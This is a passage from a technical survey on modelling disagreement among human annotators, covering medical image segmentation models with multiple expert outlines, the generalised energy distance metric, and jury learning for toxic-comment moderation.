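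Deng and colleagues found that annotators with similar answering habits also tended to share some demographic features. They sorted the annotators in the sentiment data into five clusters, and the most typical demographic features differed between clusters. This shows an association, but not that using annotators' age or gender would have improved the predictions.

The *ecological fallacy* is inferring a person's view from the average of their group. Suppose equal numbers of women and men rate an image, and 60% of the women and 40% of the men find it harmful. This gap is much larger than most in DIVE. A model that predicts "harmful" for every woman and "not harmful" for every man is still wrong about 40% of them. The variance between the two groups is 0.01 and the total variance of the answers is 0.25, so gender explains only 4% of the variation. Demographic inputs may therefore be useless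 for predicting one person's answer, even if they are good enough to estimate how a different mix of annotators would vote.

### Language models as stand-ins for annotators

A simpler approach is to skip the training and ask a language model to answer as a certain kind of person. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small Gemma model that has 4 billion parameters and accepts both text and images. They gave it the same instructions as DIVE's human annotators and asked it to rate the harm of each image as a member of a given demographic group would. They then used Kendall's tau to compare the model's ratings with those of real people from that group.

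Without a group in the prompt, tau averaged 0.024, which is practically no relationship. With a group it rose to 0.23, which is still low, and adding examples made little further difference. The increase doesn't prove the model captured how the groups differ. The differences between DIVE's groups are far too small to explain such a large improvement, so the longer prompt probably made the model better at rating harm in general. A prompt with the wrong group would test this. If it raised tau just as much, the demographic details would not be the cause. A larger, more recent model might do much better.

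Rastogi and colleagues also tested two automatic safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, which give one verdict for everyone. LlavaGuard called 34% of the images unsafe and ShieldGemma 25%, close to the 24% that annotators trained in safety policy called unsafe. Both classifiers and the trained annotators judged 307 of the 450 images in the bias category safe. Compared with the most common rating among DIVE's annotators, all three missed many biased images but far fewer sexually explicit ones. Agreement between an automatic judge and trained annotators is therefore weak evidence that the judge reflects the wider public's views.

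Xu and Jurgens also warn that simulated people's answers depend heavily on the prompt's wording and the choice of model, and may reproduce stereotypes. The characteristics that researchers usually put in such prompts explain only a small part of how real people's answers vary.

The survey reports two findings from 2026 on whether language models benefit from reasoning before they answer. Ni and colleagues found that simple step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of disagreement in models trained with RLHF. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning mainly determines which answer ranks first, and does less to make the shares of the other answers accurate.

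Both can be true, as the earlier example of ten annotators who split 60%, 30% and 10% between "yes", "unsure" and "no" shows. Suppose a model first gives 90% to "unsure" and 5% to each of the others, and after reasoning gives 90% to "yes" instead. The KL divergence from the annotators' answers improves from 1.78 to 0.52 bits. But the model is just as overconfident as before, and anyone reading its output would think almost nobody disagreed.

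### New annotators, mistakes and privacy

A model trained on known annotators has no information about how a new one rates. Deng and colleagues tested their embeddings on annotators who were not in the training data. On four of the five tasks, accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of the model that used only the text, and usually slightly below it. On sentiment, where embeddings had helped most, accuracy was 43.9% for the text-only model, 40.8% with annotator embeddings and 37.0% with annotation embeddings. For a new annotator, it is safer to start with a prediction for the average annotator and collect a few ratings from the new one before making individual predictions.

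An annotator-aware model also learns a person's mistakes. Random mistakes do limited damage if there is enough data. Guan and colleagues changed half of the labels in a set of 50,000 handwritten digits to random wrong digits, and the error on clean test images rose only from 1.0% to 2.3%. But an individual annotator may have only 40 labels, too few for random mistakes to cancel out. Systematic mistakes are worse, because more data makes the model better at repeating them. If someone has misread the question or always confuses geese with ducks, a model can predict their answers perfectly by reproducing the mistake, so high accuracy for an annotator doesn't prove that the model has captured an opinion.

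Davani and colleagues suggest that selecting the best-performing annotator heads could improve results, but they also warn that favouring heads to match the majority may exclude minority views even more than ordinary voting does.

The same researchers ask developers to consider how many annotators a dataset has, because the model represents people's personal preferences and biases. With 18 annotators, someone who knows who took part might be able to work out which head belongs to whom, even without demographic details. The model can also predict how a person would answer questions they never saw, including how they would judge a post about their own religion or employer. Permission to publish someone's past answers doesn't obviously cover these predictions, so a team that plans to model individuals should ask for separate permission.

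## Image segmentation with several valid outlines

Separate soft labels for each aspect lose the links between an annotator's answers. This problem is much larger in *segmentation* (marking the pixels that belong to an object), because an outline contains a yes/no decision for every pixel and these decisions depend on each other. A radiologist who considers a spot on a lung scan harmless marks none of it, while a colleague who considers it abnormal marks all of it.

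### Why averaging outlines fails

Suppose three experts agree on the core of a tumour, but each thinks it extends in a different direction. A majority vote on each pixel keeps only the core, which is smaller than any expert's outline. If each expert instead includes a different pair of the three extensions, every extension gets two votes, so the majority outline contains all three and is larger than any expert's outline.

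Soft labels for each pixel don't record which pixels an expert marked together. If half of the experts outline a spot of 100 pixels and the other half mark nothing, every pixel in the spot has a soft label of 0.5. The labels would be the same if half of the experts had marked only the left side and half only the right. A program that used these labels to sample each pixel independently would mark about 50 scattered pixels and would almost never reproduce an expert's outline.

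An ordinary classifier gives every possible answer a probability, but an image of 128 by 128 pixels has 2^16,384 possible outlines. Researchers therefore train models to generate complete outlines, so that each kind appears about as often as experts would draw it.

### The Probabilistic U-Net

*A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known model of this type. A U-Net is a network that shrinks an image to capture its overall content, then enlarges the result to make a prediction for every pixel. Kohl and colleagues added a *latent variable* z, a list of six numbers that determines which of the possible outlines the model produces. The model has to learn how to use these numbers, because nobody specifies what they mean.

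Each training step uses one image and one expert's outline:

1. The *prior network* receives only the image. It predicts a mean and a variance for each of the six numbers, which together describe the range of outlines that experts might draw.
2. The *posterior network* receives the image and the expert's outline. It predicts its own means and variances, which describe where this outline lies within that range.
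3. The program draws z at random from the posterior network's distribution and attaches the same six numbers to the U-Net's output at every pixel.
4. Three small layers turn this combination into a predicted outline.
5. The program adjusts all the networks to reduce the loss.

The loss is

L = cross-entropy(expert's outline, predicted outline) + β × KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The first term makes the posterior network put useful information about the outline into z. The second term pulls the prior and posterior distributions together. For the spot that half of the experts consider harmless, the posterior network can assign "outline" and "nothing" to different values of z. The prior network's input doesn't show which expert will come next, so its distribution has to cover both.

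The posterior network is used only during training. After that, the model draws z from the prior network's distribution and produces one outline per draw. Every pixel gets the same z, so the pixels change together and the outline is coherent. Further outlines take little extra compute because only the last small layers run again.

In a version of the model with only two latent numbers, one roughly controlled a lesion's size, down to no lesion, and the other seemed to control its shape. For one scan, three radiologists had outlined a lesion and a fourth had marked nothing. The three outlines were within one standard deviation of the prior's centre, while the empty one was almost four away, where random draws rarely land. The model could produce "no lesion" as an answer, but probably assigned it too low a probability.

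### Lung scans and the generalised energy distance

Kohl and colleagues tested the model on LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 lung scans. Four of twelve radiologists examined each scan. Each radiologist first outlined abnormal spots alone, then saw the other three radiologists' outlines without names and could revise. Kohl and colleagues used the outlines from this second round, so the disagreements in their data remained after the radiologists had a chance to correct oversights.

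The researchers cropped a square image around every spot that at least one radiologist had outlined. This produced 8,882 images for training and 1,992 for testing. Each image has four outlines, up to three of which can be empty. The researchers acknowledge that the cropped task has no direct clinical use, since a doctor also has to find the spots.

To compare a set of generated outlines with a set of experts' outlines, they used the *generalised energy distance*:

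D² = 2E[d(S, Y)] − E[d(S, S′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)]

S and S′ are random outlines from the model, Y and Y′ are random outlines from the experts, and E stands for the average. The distance d between two outlines is 1 minus their overlap, which is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. If both outlines are empty, d is 0. The score is 0 when the model produces each outline as often as the experts do.

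Suppose one expert outlines a lesion and the other marks nothing. Two random draws from these experts differ half the time, so E[d(Y, Y′)] is 0.5. A model that always outlines the lesion is at distance 0 from one expert and 1 from the other, and its own outlines never differ. Its score is 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The table compares this with other models:

| What the model produces | Average distance from the experts | Average distance between its own outlines | Score |
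|---|---|---|---|
| Always the whole lesion | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always half of the lesion | 0.75 | 0 | 1.0 |
| The whole lesion half the time, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each pixel of the lesion at random | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The compromise, half of the lesion, gets the worst score because it matches neither expert. But the formula has a weakness, shown in the last row: it subtracts the variety among the model's own outlines, so scattered pixels that no radiologist would draw score better than an outline identical to one expert's.

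Rahman, Valanarasu and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation using Diffusion Models*, criticise the generalised energy distance for this reason, citing *A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities* (2019). In one of their examples, a model that missed most of the lesions still scored better than theirs. They propose a score that combines how much of the lesion the outlines cover together, how well the best outline matches each expert's, and whether the outlines vary about as much as the experts' do. *Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation Using Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge* (2025) adopts this approach but criticises the part that measures variety and proposes a replacement. Most papers still report the generalised energy distance, so readers should also look at examples of the outlines.

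#### Results on the lung scans

The Probabilistic U-Net's average score on the test images was 0.811 with one outline per image, 0.388 with four, 0.321 with eight and 0.287 with 16. This decrease comes almost entirely from how the score is calculated, although Kohl and colleagues interpret it as a better match with the experts. Their formula compares each generated outline with all the others and also with itself, and the self-comparison always gives 0. In the example with two experts, even a perfect model would therefore average 0.5/n with n outlines. The expression 0.252 + 0.56/n matches all four published scores to within 0.004. Scores are comparable only if they were calculated with the same number of outlines.

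When each method produced 4, 8 or 16 outlines per image, the Probabilistic U-Net did better than all four alternatives tested. One alternative was a group of separately trained U-Nets, each of which tended to learn only the most common answer.

Four radiologists are too few to show whether a model gets the frequencies right, so Kohl and colleagues also built a test with known frequencies. In photographs of streets, they randomly renamed five categories, for example changing "car" to "car 2" with a probability of 6/17. This created 32 possible versions of each label map, with probabilities from 0.5% to 10.9%. Only the Probabilistic U-Net closely reproduced these frequencies, including the rare ones. The test is artificial, but it provides stronger evidence than the lung scans do that the method can learn uncommon answers.

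Six numbers may be too few for an image with many objects whose outlines can vary separately. The hierarchical version from 2019 uses latent variables at several scales, from the whole image down to small details. On microscope images with many neighbouring cells, it reduced the error in grouping pixels into cells from 0.52 to 0.06.

### Separating annotator error from the true outline

The Probabilistic U-Net treats every expert's outline as valid. In *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images*, Zhang, Tanno and colleagues (2020) instead assume that every object has one true boundary, which annotators reproduce with errors. One network predicts the true outline, and another predicts a confusion matrix for each annotator at every pixel. The model can therefore represent an annotator who is reliable in the middle of a lesion but draws its edge too far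 out. As in Tanno and colleagues' classifier, an extra loss term pushes the model to attribute as much of the disagreement as possible to the annotators.

The researchers measured success with the *Dice score*, which is twice the shared area of two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. On brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, they simulated annotators by distorting known outlines. Their method scored 68%. Training on outlines combined with STAPLE, a standard method that weights experts by their estimated reliability, scored 55%, and training on majority votes scored 48%. With only one outline per image, their method scored 56% and STAPLE 36%.

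The simulation had one true outline by design, so it could not test that assumption. LIDC-IDRI has no true outline available, so Zhang and colleagues combined the four radiologists' outlines with STAPLE and treated the result as the truth. A good score on those scans therefore shows agreement with another aggregation method. Their model also treats an annotator's errors at different pixels as independent, so random draws from it could again produce scattered pixels.

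Zhang and colleagues themselves think some of the variation is inherent in the image and some is due to human error. They suggest using annotators' years of experience, or a small set of carefully checked outlines, to tell the two apart.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the scan, until an outline remains. Different noise leads to a different outline, so the model needs no separate prior network to produce variety. Rahman and colleagues applied this method to lung scans, ultrasound and brain images, and reported results as good as or better than those of earlier models.

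Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Based Ambiguous Image Segmentation*, could not reproduce those results. In the published code, they found that the part that was supposed to capture the experts' disagreement produced numbers that the rest of the model never used. They then built their own diffusion model and compared it with older models of similar size on LIDC-IDRI, with 16 outlines per image:

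| Model | Lesion in the centre | Random part of the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic U-Net, retuned | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Probabilistic U-Net with a more flexible latent distribution | 0.253 | 0.320 |
| Diffusion model | 0.233 | 0.312 |

On the usual images, the diffusion model barely outperformed the Probabilistic U-Net, which is seven years older. Christensen and colleagues explain that a lesion in the centre of the picture is easy to outline, so the main challenge is guessing how many radiologists marked nothing, which the Probabilistic U-Net already does well. For the second version of the test, they cut out random parts of the same images to make the lesion's location and shape less obvious. The diffusion model's advantage was larger on this version, but its lead over the more flexible Probabilistic U-Net was still small.

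### A range of outlines and a named expert's style

A hospital may want to know both the range of opinion and what a particular radiologist would draw. *Diversified and Personalized Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduces D-Persona, a two-stage method designed to provide both.

In the first stage, they train a Probabilistic U-Net with an extra requirement on the ten outlines it draws for each image. The area inside all ten should match the area inside all the experts' outlines, and the area inside at least one of the ten should match the area inside at least one expert's outline. This discourages the model from producing nearly identical outlines. In the second stage, they keep that model fixed and train a small network for each expert to find the values of z that produce outlines in that expert's style. These values resemble an annotator embedding,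 except that they also depend on the image.

D-Persona was tested on NPC-170, a set of scans from 170 patients with cancer behind the nose, all outlined by the same four radiologists. With 50 outlines per image, its generalised energy distance was 0.236, compared with 0.447 for the Probabilistic U-Net (lower is better). But D-Persona was less successful at imitating individuals. For three of the four radiologists, an ordinary U-Net trained only on that person's outlines came closer to their work.

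Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation*, did better with ProSeg, which has one latent variable for the expert's preferences and another for the ambiguity of the image. They used 120 patients with the same kind of cancer. The table shows the Dice scores in both studies:

| Radiologist | Own U-Net (Wu) | D-Persona | Own U-Net (Liu) | ProSeg |
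|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 85.9% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 75.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 76.3% | 75.2% | 77.4% | 80.7% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 80.8% |

ProSeg matched each of the four radiologists' outlines more closely than the separate U-Nets did, so it seems to have learned something useful about each radiologist from the others' outlines.

The corresponding results on LIDC-IDRI are much weaker evidence about personal style. Twelve radiologists shared the work, so Wu and colleagues sorted each image's four outlines by size and assigned the smallest to "expert 1" and the largest to "expert 4". Liu and colleagues did the same and called these experts "virtual". A model that imitates "expert 1" learns to draw small outlines, but no single radiologist drew all the outlines it learned from.

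#### The best scores so far

Recent papers compare models on a smaller set of 1,609 LIDC-IDRI images. With 50 outlines per image, the Probabilistic U-Net scores 0.217, D-Persona 0.136 and ProSeg 0.108, where lower is better. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (Karimijafarbigloo, Khosravi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best score, 0.105. Its Harmonizer Network is designed to remove differences between scanners before it learns differences between experts. These scores are not comparable with those of Kohl or Christensen, who used more images and fewer outlines per image.

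The Harmonizer Network's lead is smaller than it looks. Karimijafarbigloo and colleagues included the generalised energy distance in the training loss, so the model was trained partly to score well on that measure. On NPC-170 it scored 0.176, compared with 0.198 for D-Persona. D-Persona's original paper reported 0.236 on the same dataset, so retraining D-Persona changed its score by more than the gap between the two models. The Harmonizer paper also has a mistake in its results for individual experts on the lung scans. It gives an average Dice score of 90.8%, but its four individual scores average 89.9%, slightly below ProSeg's 90.3%.

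### Annotators' own uncertainty in murky water

None of these medical datasets records how sure the experts were of their outlines. In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026) asked annotators how sure they were. They used photographs of five underwater scenes, each at three levels of *turbidity* (cloudiness), with objects such as rocks, mugs and rubbish. The objects stayed in place as the water became cloudier, so outlines from the clear photographs could serve as the correct answer for the murky ones.

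The 104 volunteers each outlined the objects in three images and gave every outline a confidence from 0 to 100%. Each image received between 11 and 36 sets of outlines.

People disagreed even in clear water, often because they understood the task differently. Of the 79 people who saw a clear image, 12 outlined the LEGO board under the objects, and two outlined only the plastic sea creatures. At medium turbidity, some people mistook bright patches on one rock for several objects, and at high turbidity, many missed objects.

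Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Its correlation with how well an outline matched the real object was 0.26 (Kendall's tau) at low and medium turbidity, and practically zero at high turbidity. Discarding outlines below any confidence threshold gave no better results than keeping them all. People who had not seen a clearer image first drew less accurate outlines of the murkiest images but were more confident in them (about 55%, compared with 30% for the others).

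Agreement between annotators was much more informative. When the researchers kept only the pixels that a large enough share of people had marked, the result matched or beat the best individual's outlines. But the best threshold changed with turbidity, and a team without a clear photograph would not know where to set it.

Combining answers also can't correct an error that everyone makes. At high turbidity, nearly all the annotators missed some of the objects in the upper half of the image, which were farther from the camera. A model trained on their outlines could reproduce the full range of answers, with a generalised energy distance of zero, and still miss those objects.

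Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that their study is small and used volunteers rather than experts. They deliberately kept the instructions vague, which increased disagreement, and did not ask the volunteers to explain their outlines.

### Few experts and one decision

Four outlines per image give only a rough idea of the range of expert opinion, and they usually miss an answer that only one radiologist in ten would give. A model can still learn that answer from similar images, but medical datasets are often small. The QuMAB paper by Zhang and colleagues lists four medical image datasets in which each annotator outlined only 24 to 55 images, far fewer than each person judged in the paper's own street ratings.

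*An Efficient Multi-Rater Setup Towards Personalized and Diversified Medical Image Segmentation* describes a method that needs fewer expert outlines. A first model learns each expert's style from as little as one outline per scan, then generates the outlines the other experts would have drawn. A second model learns the range of opinion from the real and generated outlines together. The generated outlines can't include a disagreement the first model failed to learn, so the method doesn't replace a wider group of experts.

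A patient also receives only one treatment, however many outlines a model produces. Rahman and colleagues point out that doctors usually combine their individual assessments into a single diagnosis, or discuss the case until they agree. Kohl and colleagues suggest that a doctor could use several outlines to decide whether to order another test, or that an expert with more information could choose among them.

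A set of complete outlines is more useful for such decisions than an average. If half of the outlines cover 100 pixels and half are empty, the average area is 50 pixels, which describes neither possibility. The separate outlines show that the doctor first has to find out whether there is a lesion. But someone still has to weigh the harm of missing a tumour against the harm of treating healthy tissue. These studies measured how well models matched experts' outlines, not whether using the models would improve doctors' decisions.

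### What carries over to subjective ratings

A model with a latent variable could generate complete sets of ratings the way the Probabilistic U-Net generates complete outlines. Each draw would be one possible annotator's ratings of an image's colours, composition and other aspects. This would preserve the links between the ratings of different aspects.

The generalised energy distance also works for ratings with a different d. If d is the number of steps between two ratings on a scale, the result is exactly twice the earth mover's distance with squared differences. With several aspects, the choice of d needs more care. Suppose half of the annotators like both the colours and the composition of an image and the other half like neither, but a model predicts that half like only the colours and half like only the composition. If d counts the aspects on which two people differ, the model gets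 a perfect score of 0, although it is wrong about every person. If d is 1 whenever two complete sets of answers differ, the score is 1.

Overlap could also replace painted area, which Eldesokey and colleagues measure for artefacts in generated images. Two people who painted similar-sized areas in opposite corners would then be at the maximum distance of 1 instead of appearing to agree.

The assumption of one true outline doesn't carry over to taste, because a clearer photograph wouldn't settle whether a poster is beautiful. By contrast, a spot on a lung scan either is or isn't cancer, and a biopsy may later show which. The underwater objects were also really there, so the researchers could tell who had missed them.

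Stated confidence also means something different for taste. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues could check it against the real objects, but no such object can show that someone who is 90% sure they like a poster is wrong. The best available check is to ask them again.

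## Combining predicted answers with a chosen jury

A model that predicts each annotator's answer can produce thousands of answers about a single comment, but a website still has to keep the comment or remove it. Counting every predicted answer equally gives the most weight to the groups that supplied the most annotators, and often nobody chose that mix on purpose. A *jury* replaces that mix with a set of annotators chosen by a stated rule.

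### How jury learning works

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed this approach for detecting toxic comments. It has five steps:

1. The developer describes the seats on the jury, of which there are normally twelve. A seat can require one characteristic, such as being a woman, or several, or it can go to a particular annotator.
2. For each seat, the program randomly picks an annotator from the dataset who fits the description.
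3. A model predicts the score that each of these jurors would give the comment, using embeddings of the comment, the person and the person's groups.
4. The program averages the predicted scores. For yes/no questions, it takes a majority vote instead.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has 100 juries, and takes the median of their averages.

The model's design is based on recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like a film. A film usually has ratings from other users, but nobody has rated a new comment, so the model uses the comment's text and how each annotator rated similar comments.

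The last step, called a *median of means*, limits the effect of unusual juries. If five juries have averages of 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4 and 3.0, the median is 1.3, while the mean is 1.64. The median doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake about most of the jurors.

Suppose 80% of annotators belong to a group whose members would all score a comment 1, and the other 20% belong to a group whose members would all score it 3. The website removes comments that score above 1.5.

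| Who decides | Average score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 1.40 | Keep |
| Nine seats for the larger group, three for the smaller | 1.50 | Keep |
| Eight seats and four | 1.67 | Remove |
| Six seats each | 2.00 | Remove |

The decision changes although every annotator's opinion stays the same.

If the seats are open to anyone, the number of jurors from the smaller group varies by chance. The median jury has two of them, and its predicted answers average 1.33, so the comment stays. But about 21% of juries have at least four and would remove it. Gordon and colleagues' interface shows how decisions vary across juries, so a developer could send comments like this one to a human moderator.

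The program can also find a *counterfactual jury*, the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the decision. If pₖ is the number of seats that group k has now and p*ₖ the number after the change, the program minimises

Σ (pₖ − p*ₖ)²

while keeping the same number of seats and moving the average to the other side of the threshold. In the example with six seats each, moving three seats to the larger group is enough.

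Applying one jury rule to predicted answers also avoids an inconsistency that Davani and colleagues describe, because the same kind of jury judges every item. When different annotators judge two comments that contain the same insult, the majority may call one hateful and the other harmless.

### What the experiments on comments found

Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments. A pool of 17,280 annotators had rated them from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five ratings per comment. If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time.

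The baseline was a language model that gave one prediction per comment, whoever was rating it. The table shows the average size of the errors in points on the scale:

| What the models predicted | Baseline | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings, all test data | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Individual ratings by Black annotators | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Individual ratings by White annotators | 0.87 | 0.60 |
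| Individual ratings by jurors whom moderators' juries selected | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| Average rating from ten annotators | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The baseline was much worse for Black annotators than for White ones, and jury learning nearly closed that gap. On all the test data, the baseline had an error of 0.90 and jury learning had an error of 0.61. A version that was given each annotator's groups but not their identity had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounts for about a third of the improvement and information about individuals accounts for the rest. This matters for juries because developers usually define seats by group, which captures the smaller part of what the model has learned about annotators.

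The last row shows that the jury model can predict the average rating of a known group, but not that it estimates general opinion better than the baseline does. The test used 550 comments with ten ratings each, and only the jury model was given the identities of the ten people who rated each comment. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of ten random ratings has a standard error of 0.38, so even a perfect prediction of the whole population's average would typically miss it by about 0.30. Gordon and colleagues attribute the jury model's gain to knowing who the ten annotators were.

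#### Juries designed by moderators

To see what juries people would choose, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to fill twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. They analysed 16 of the juries, because two moderators had misunderstood the category "other". Non-White people's share of the seats was 2.9 times their share of the dataset's annotators, and non-binary people's was 31.5 times. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted.

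On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the baseline's decisions. Annotators had disagreed more about the reversed comments (46.4% of the time) than about the others (37.2%).

However, the comparison changed both the jury and the model, and some comments close to the threshold would probably have been classified differently with any new model. The researchers could have isolated the jury's effect by also running the jury model with the dataset's original mix of annotators. They also didn't test whether the moderators' communities preferred the new decisions, so the 13.6% change in decisions may not be an improvement.

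All of this evidence comes from text. Gordon and colleagues say the design would also work with image embeddings, and imagine an amateur poster designer consulting juries with different tastes, but they tested neither idea.

### The people a comment is about

Several moderators wanted more seats for the people a comment targets. Gordon and colleagues allow for this with *conditional juries*, in which some seats depend on the item. For example, six seats could stay the same while the other six go to women when a post is about sexual harassment.

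A developer who chooses a jury still has to recognise whom a comment targets. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) point out in *When the Majority is Wrong* that the developer may fail to do so, or may choose jurors who confirm the developer's own view. They automated this step for the same set of toxic comments, using one model to predict which groups a comment could harm and another to predict how annotators from those groups would rate it.

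| Ratings by members of the targeted group | Error, text only | Error, with information about annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Variance between members | 1.69 | 1.22 |

The improvement in the last row is useful because it helps show when members of the group disagree among themselves. The errors are still large, though, and the table measures them only for annotators in the groups that the first model predicted, so it doesn't count mistakes in choosing the group. If that model mistakes an insult to Muslims for an insult to immigrants, the predictions of immigrants' ratings can be perfect even though the system has consulted the wrong group. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the first model named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least partly the right ones for 81%.

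The second model received a written description of each annotator's demographics and answers to a short survey about their experiences online, instead of a code for each annotator. This lowered the error for individual ratings across all annotators from 0.88 to 0.69. But more than 91% of the distinct descriptions belonged to only one annotator, and the same people could appear in the training and test data, so the model may have partly learned to recognise individuals.

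A simpler version used only race, the kinds of social media someone used, and whether they considered toxic posts a problem. It is more convincing because an average of 31 annotators shared each combination of these three facts. Its error was 0.79, the same as with all the demographic details. The question about toxic posts was about as useful on its own as race (errors of 0.87 and 0.88). A team may therefore be able to describe jurors by their views and experiences, and collect less sensitive information about them.

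### Sending difficult cases to people

Predictions can also help a team decide when to ask real people. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built Venire for volunteer moderators on Reddit, where one person usually decides whether a comment breaks the rules. The system predicts how every moderator on the team would decide and recommends some cases for a vote.

In simulations, the researchers took one annotator's answer as the first decision. If the case went to a panel, a second annotator voted, and a third broke any tie. A decision counted as consistent if it matched the majority answer among everyone who had rated the comment.

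The best method sent a case to a panel when the first decision differed from the predicted majority. On the toxicity data, sending just over 30% of cases achieved nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset, where 34 crowdworkers applied a real community's rule against rudeness, about 60% had to go to a panel. That dataset was closer to a moderation log because it had only 3,280 training comments with one answer each.

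Sending panels the cases where the model predicted the most disagreement did little for consistency. If 60% of moderators would remove a comment, one random moderator agrees with the majority 60% of the time, and a panel of three does so 65% of the time. If 90% would remove it, a panel raises the rate of agreement from 90% to 97%. Nearly all of that gain comes from the one time in ten when the first moderator is in the minority, which is when the best method calls a panel.

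Consistency here means agreement with the majority, so the simulations don't show whether panels protect minority views. Selecting cases by predicted disagreement was still better than chance at finding cases on which moderators differed, which could help a team see where its rules are unclear.

Eight moderators discussed early designs, and six later tried the finished system on real comments from outside their own communities. They liked it as a safety net for new moderators, but some worried about extra work and delays. Koshy and colleagues have not tested it in a live community.

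### A community's own standard for images

In the closest work on generated images, a single representative makes the decision. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes *community scorers*, which are models that predict how well an image shows a community in the way its members want to be seen. The paper covers scorers for three disability organisations, one representing people with impaired vision in Kenya and two representing people with dwarfism, in Kenya and in the United States.

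Each organisation chose a lead, who worked with members to collect 400 photographs that showed the community as it wished to be seen. For the organisation representing people with impaired vision, this involved a workshop with 16 people and consultations with more than 50 others over three months. The lead then rated about 300 generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers used these ratings to train a language model that accepts images.

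They tested each scorer on 90 to 120 images made from new prompts. The table shows how closely its ranking matched the lead's, measured with Kendall's tau:

| Community | Same model without the ratings | LLaVAScore, an existing measure | Community scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired vision, Kenya | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Dwarfism, Kenya | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

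Training on the lead's ratings clearly helped in all three cases. The scorers also did better than LLaVAScore each time, but none of those differences was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

As filters, the scorers let through 20% to 50% of the images that the leads considered bad, while the untrained model let through 95% to 100%. The scorers also rejected 10% to 31% of the good ones. The researchers had already removed the most offensive images by hand to spare the leads, so the results don't show whether a scorer would catch those.

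A scorer predicts the lead's ratings, which may differ from other members' ratings. The consultation gives the lead a better claim to speak for the community than a randomly chosen annotator, but it settles disagreements before anyone records a rating. When the lead of the organisation for people with impaired vision rated some images again six months later, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some ratings changed because the lead noticed errors, such as an unrealistic guide dog. Asking other members to rate some of the same images would show how well the scorer reflects the community's opinion.

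### Objections to chosen juries

#### The choice of seats is a value judgement

Calculation can't settle whether a jury should resemble the general public, a website's users or the people a comment could harm. Gordon and colleagues argue that every classifier trained on people's labels already has an implicit jury. In their dataset, that jury was 74% White, though nobody had chosen that makeup. When developers state a jury's makeup explicitly, other people can object to it.

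This is a good argument for publishing the choice, but it doesn't make the choice fair. A company could also avoid blame by saying that the jurors made the decision. Gordon and colleagues consider this a real risk and say the organisation remains responsible.

#### Members of a group disagree

Jury learning samples individuals, so two women on a jury can have opposing views. But the researchers acknowledge that the final verdict still hides this disagreement unless the developer also looks at how the individual juries voted.

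Assigning jury seats by group may also have little effect. In the earlier example, the two groups held completely different opinions. Suppose instead that 30% of the smaller group and 17.5% of the larger group would score the comment 3. The overall average is still 1.4, but a jury with six seats for each group averages only 1.475, and the comment stays. Most of the group differences in DIVE, the dataset of harm ratings for generated images, were smaller than this.

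A developer could define the seats by how people answer, for example with the clusters that Belay and colleagues formed from annotators' agreement. Such seats would represent opinions more directly, but would also make it easier to choose jurors who will give the answer the developer wants.

#### Nobody asked the jurors

A predicted juror can't explain a decision, hear another juror's argument or notice that a word has acquired a new meaning. The predictions are also off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale where one point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". Taking the median of 100 juries reduces random errors, but if the model makes consistent errors on a dialect, its predictions may be wrong for every juror who speaks it.

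Supporters can reply that no website could ask twelve people about every comment, and that a baseline that ignores individuals makes larger errors. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to find items on which a community should be consulted, not to replace its members' involvement. Venire's approach fits this advice. It may be reasonable to let a predicted jury handle the cases where nearly all juries agree, and to ask people about the rest and about a random sample of the easy ones. The sample is needed to detect cases where the model is confident but wrong.

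#### A designer can choose the jury to get a result

The search for a counterfactual jury calculates the smallest change of seats that reverses a decision. This makes it easy for a developer who wants to keep a profitable but offensive advertisement to find a jury that approves it. Outsiders can use the same search to expose such a choice of jury, because it shows when a decision depends on one or two seats.

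Gordon and colleagues suggest publishing the jury's composition and letting anyone test others. A team should also set the composition before it sees the verdicts, and write down in advance any rule that changes the jury from item to item.

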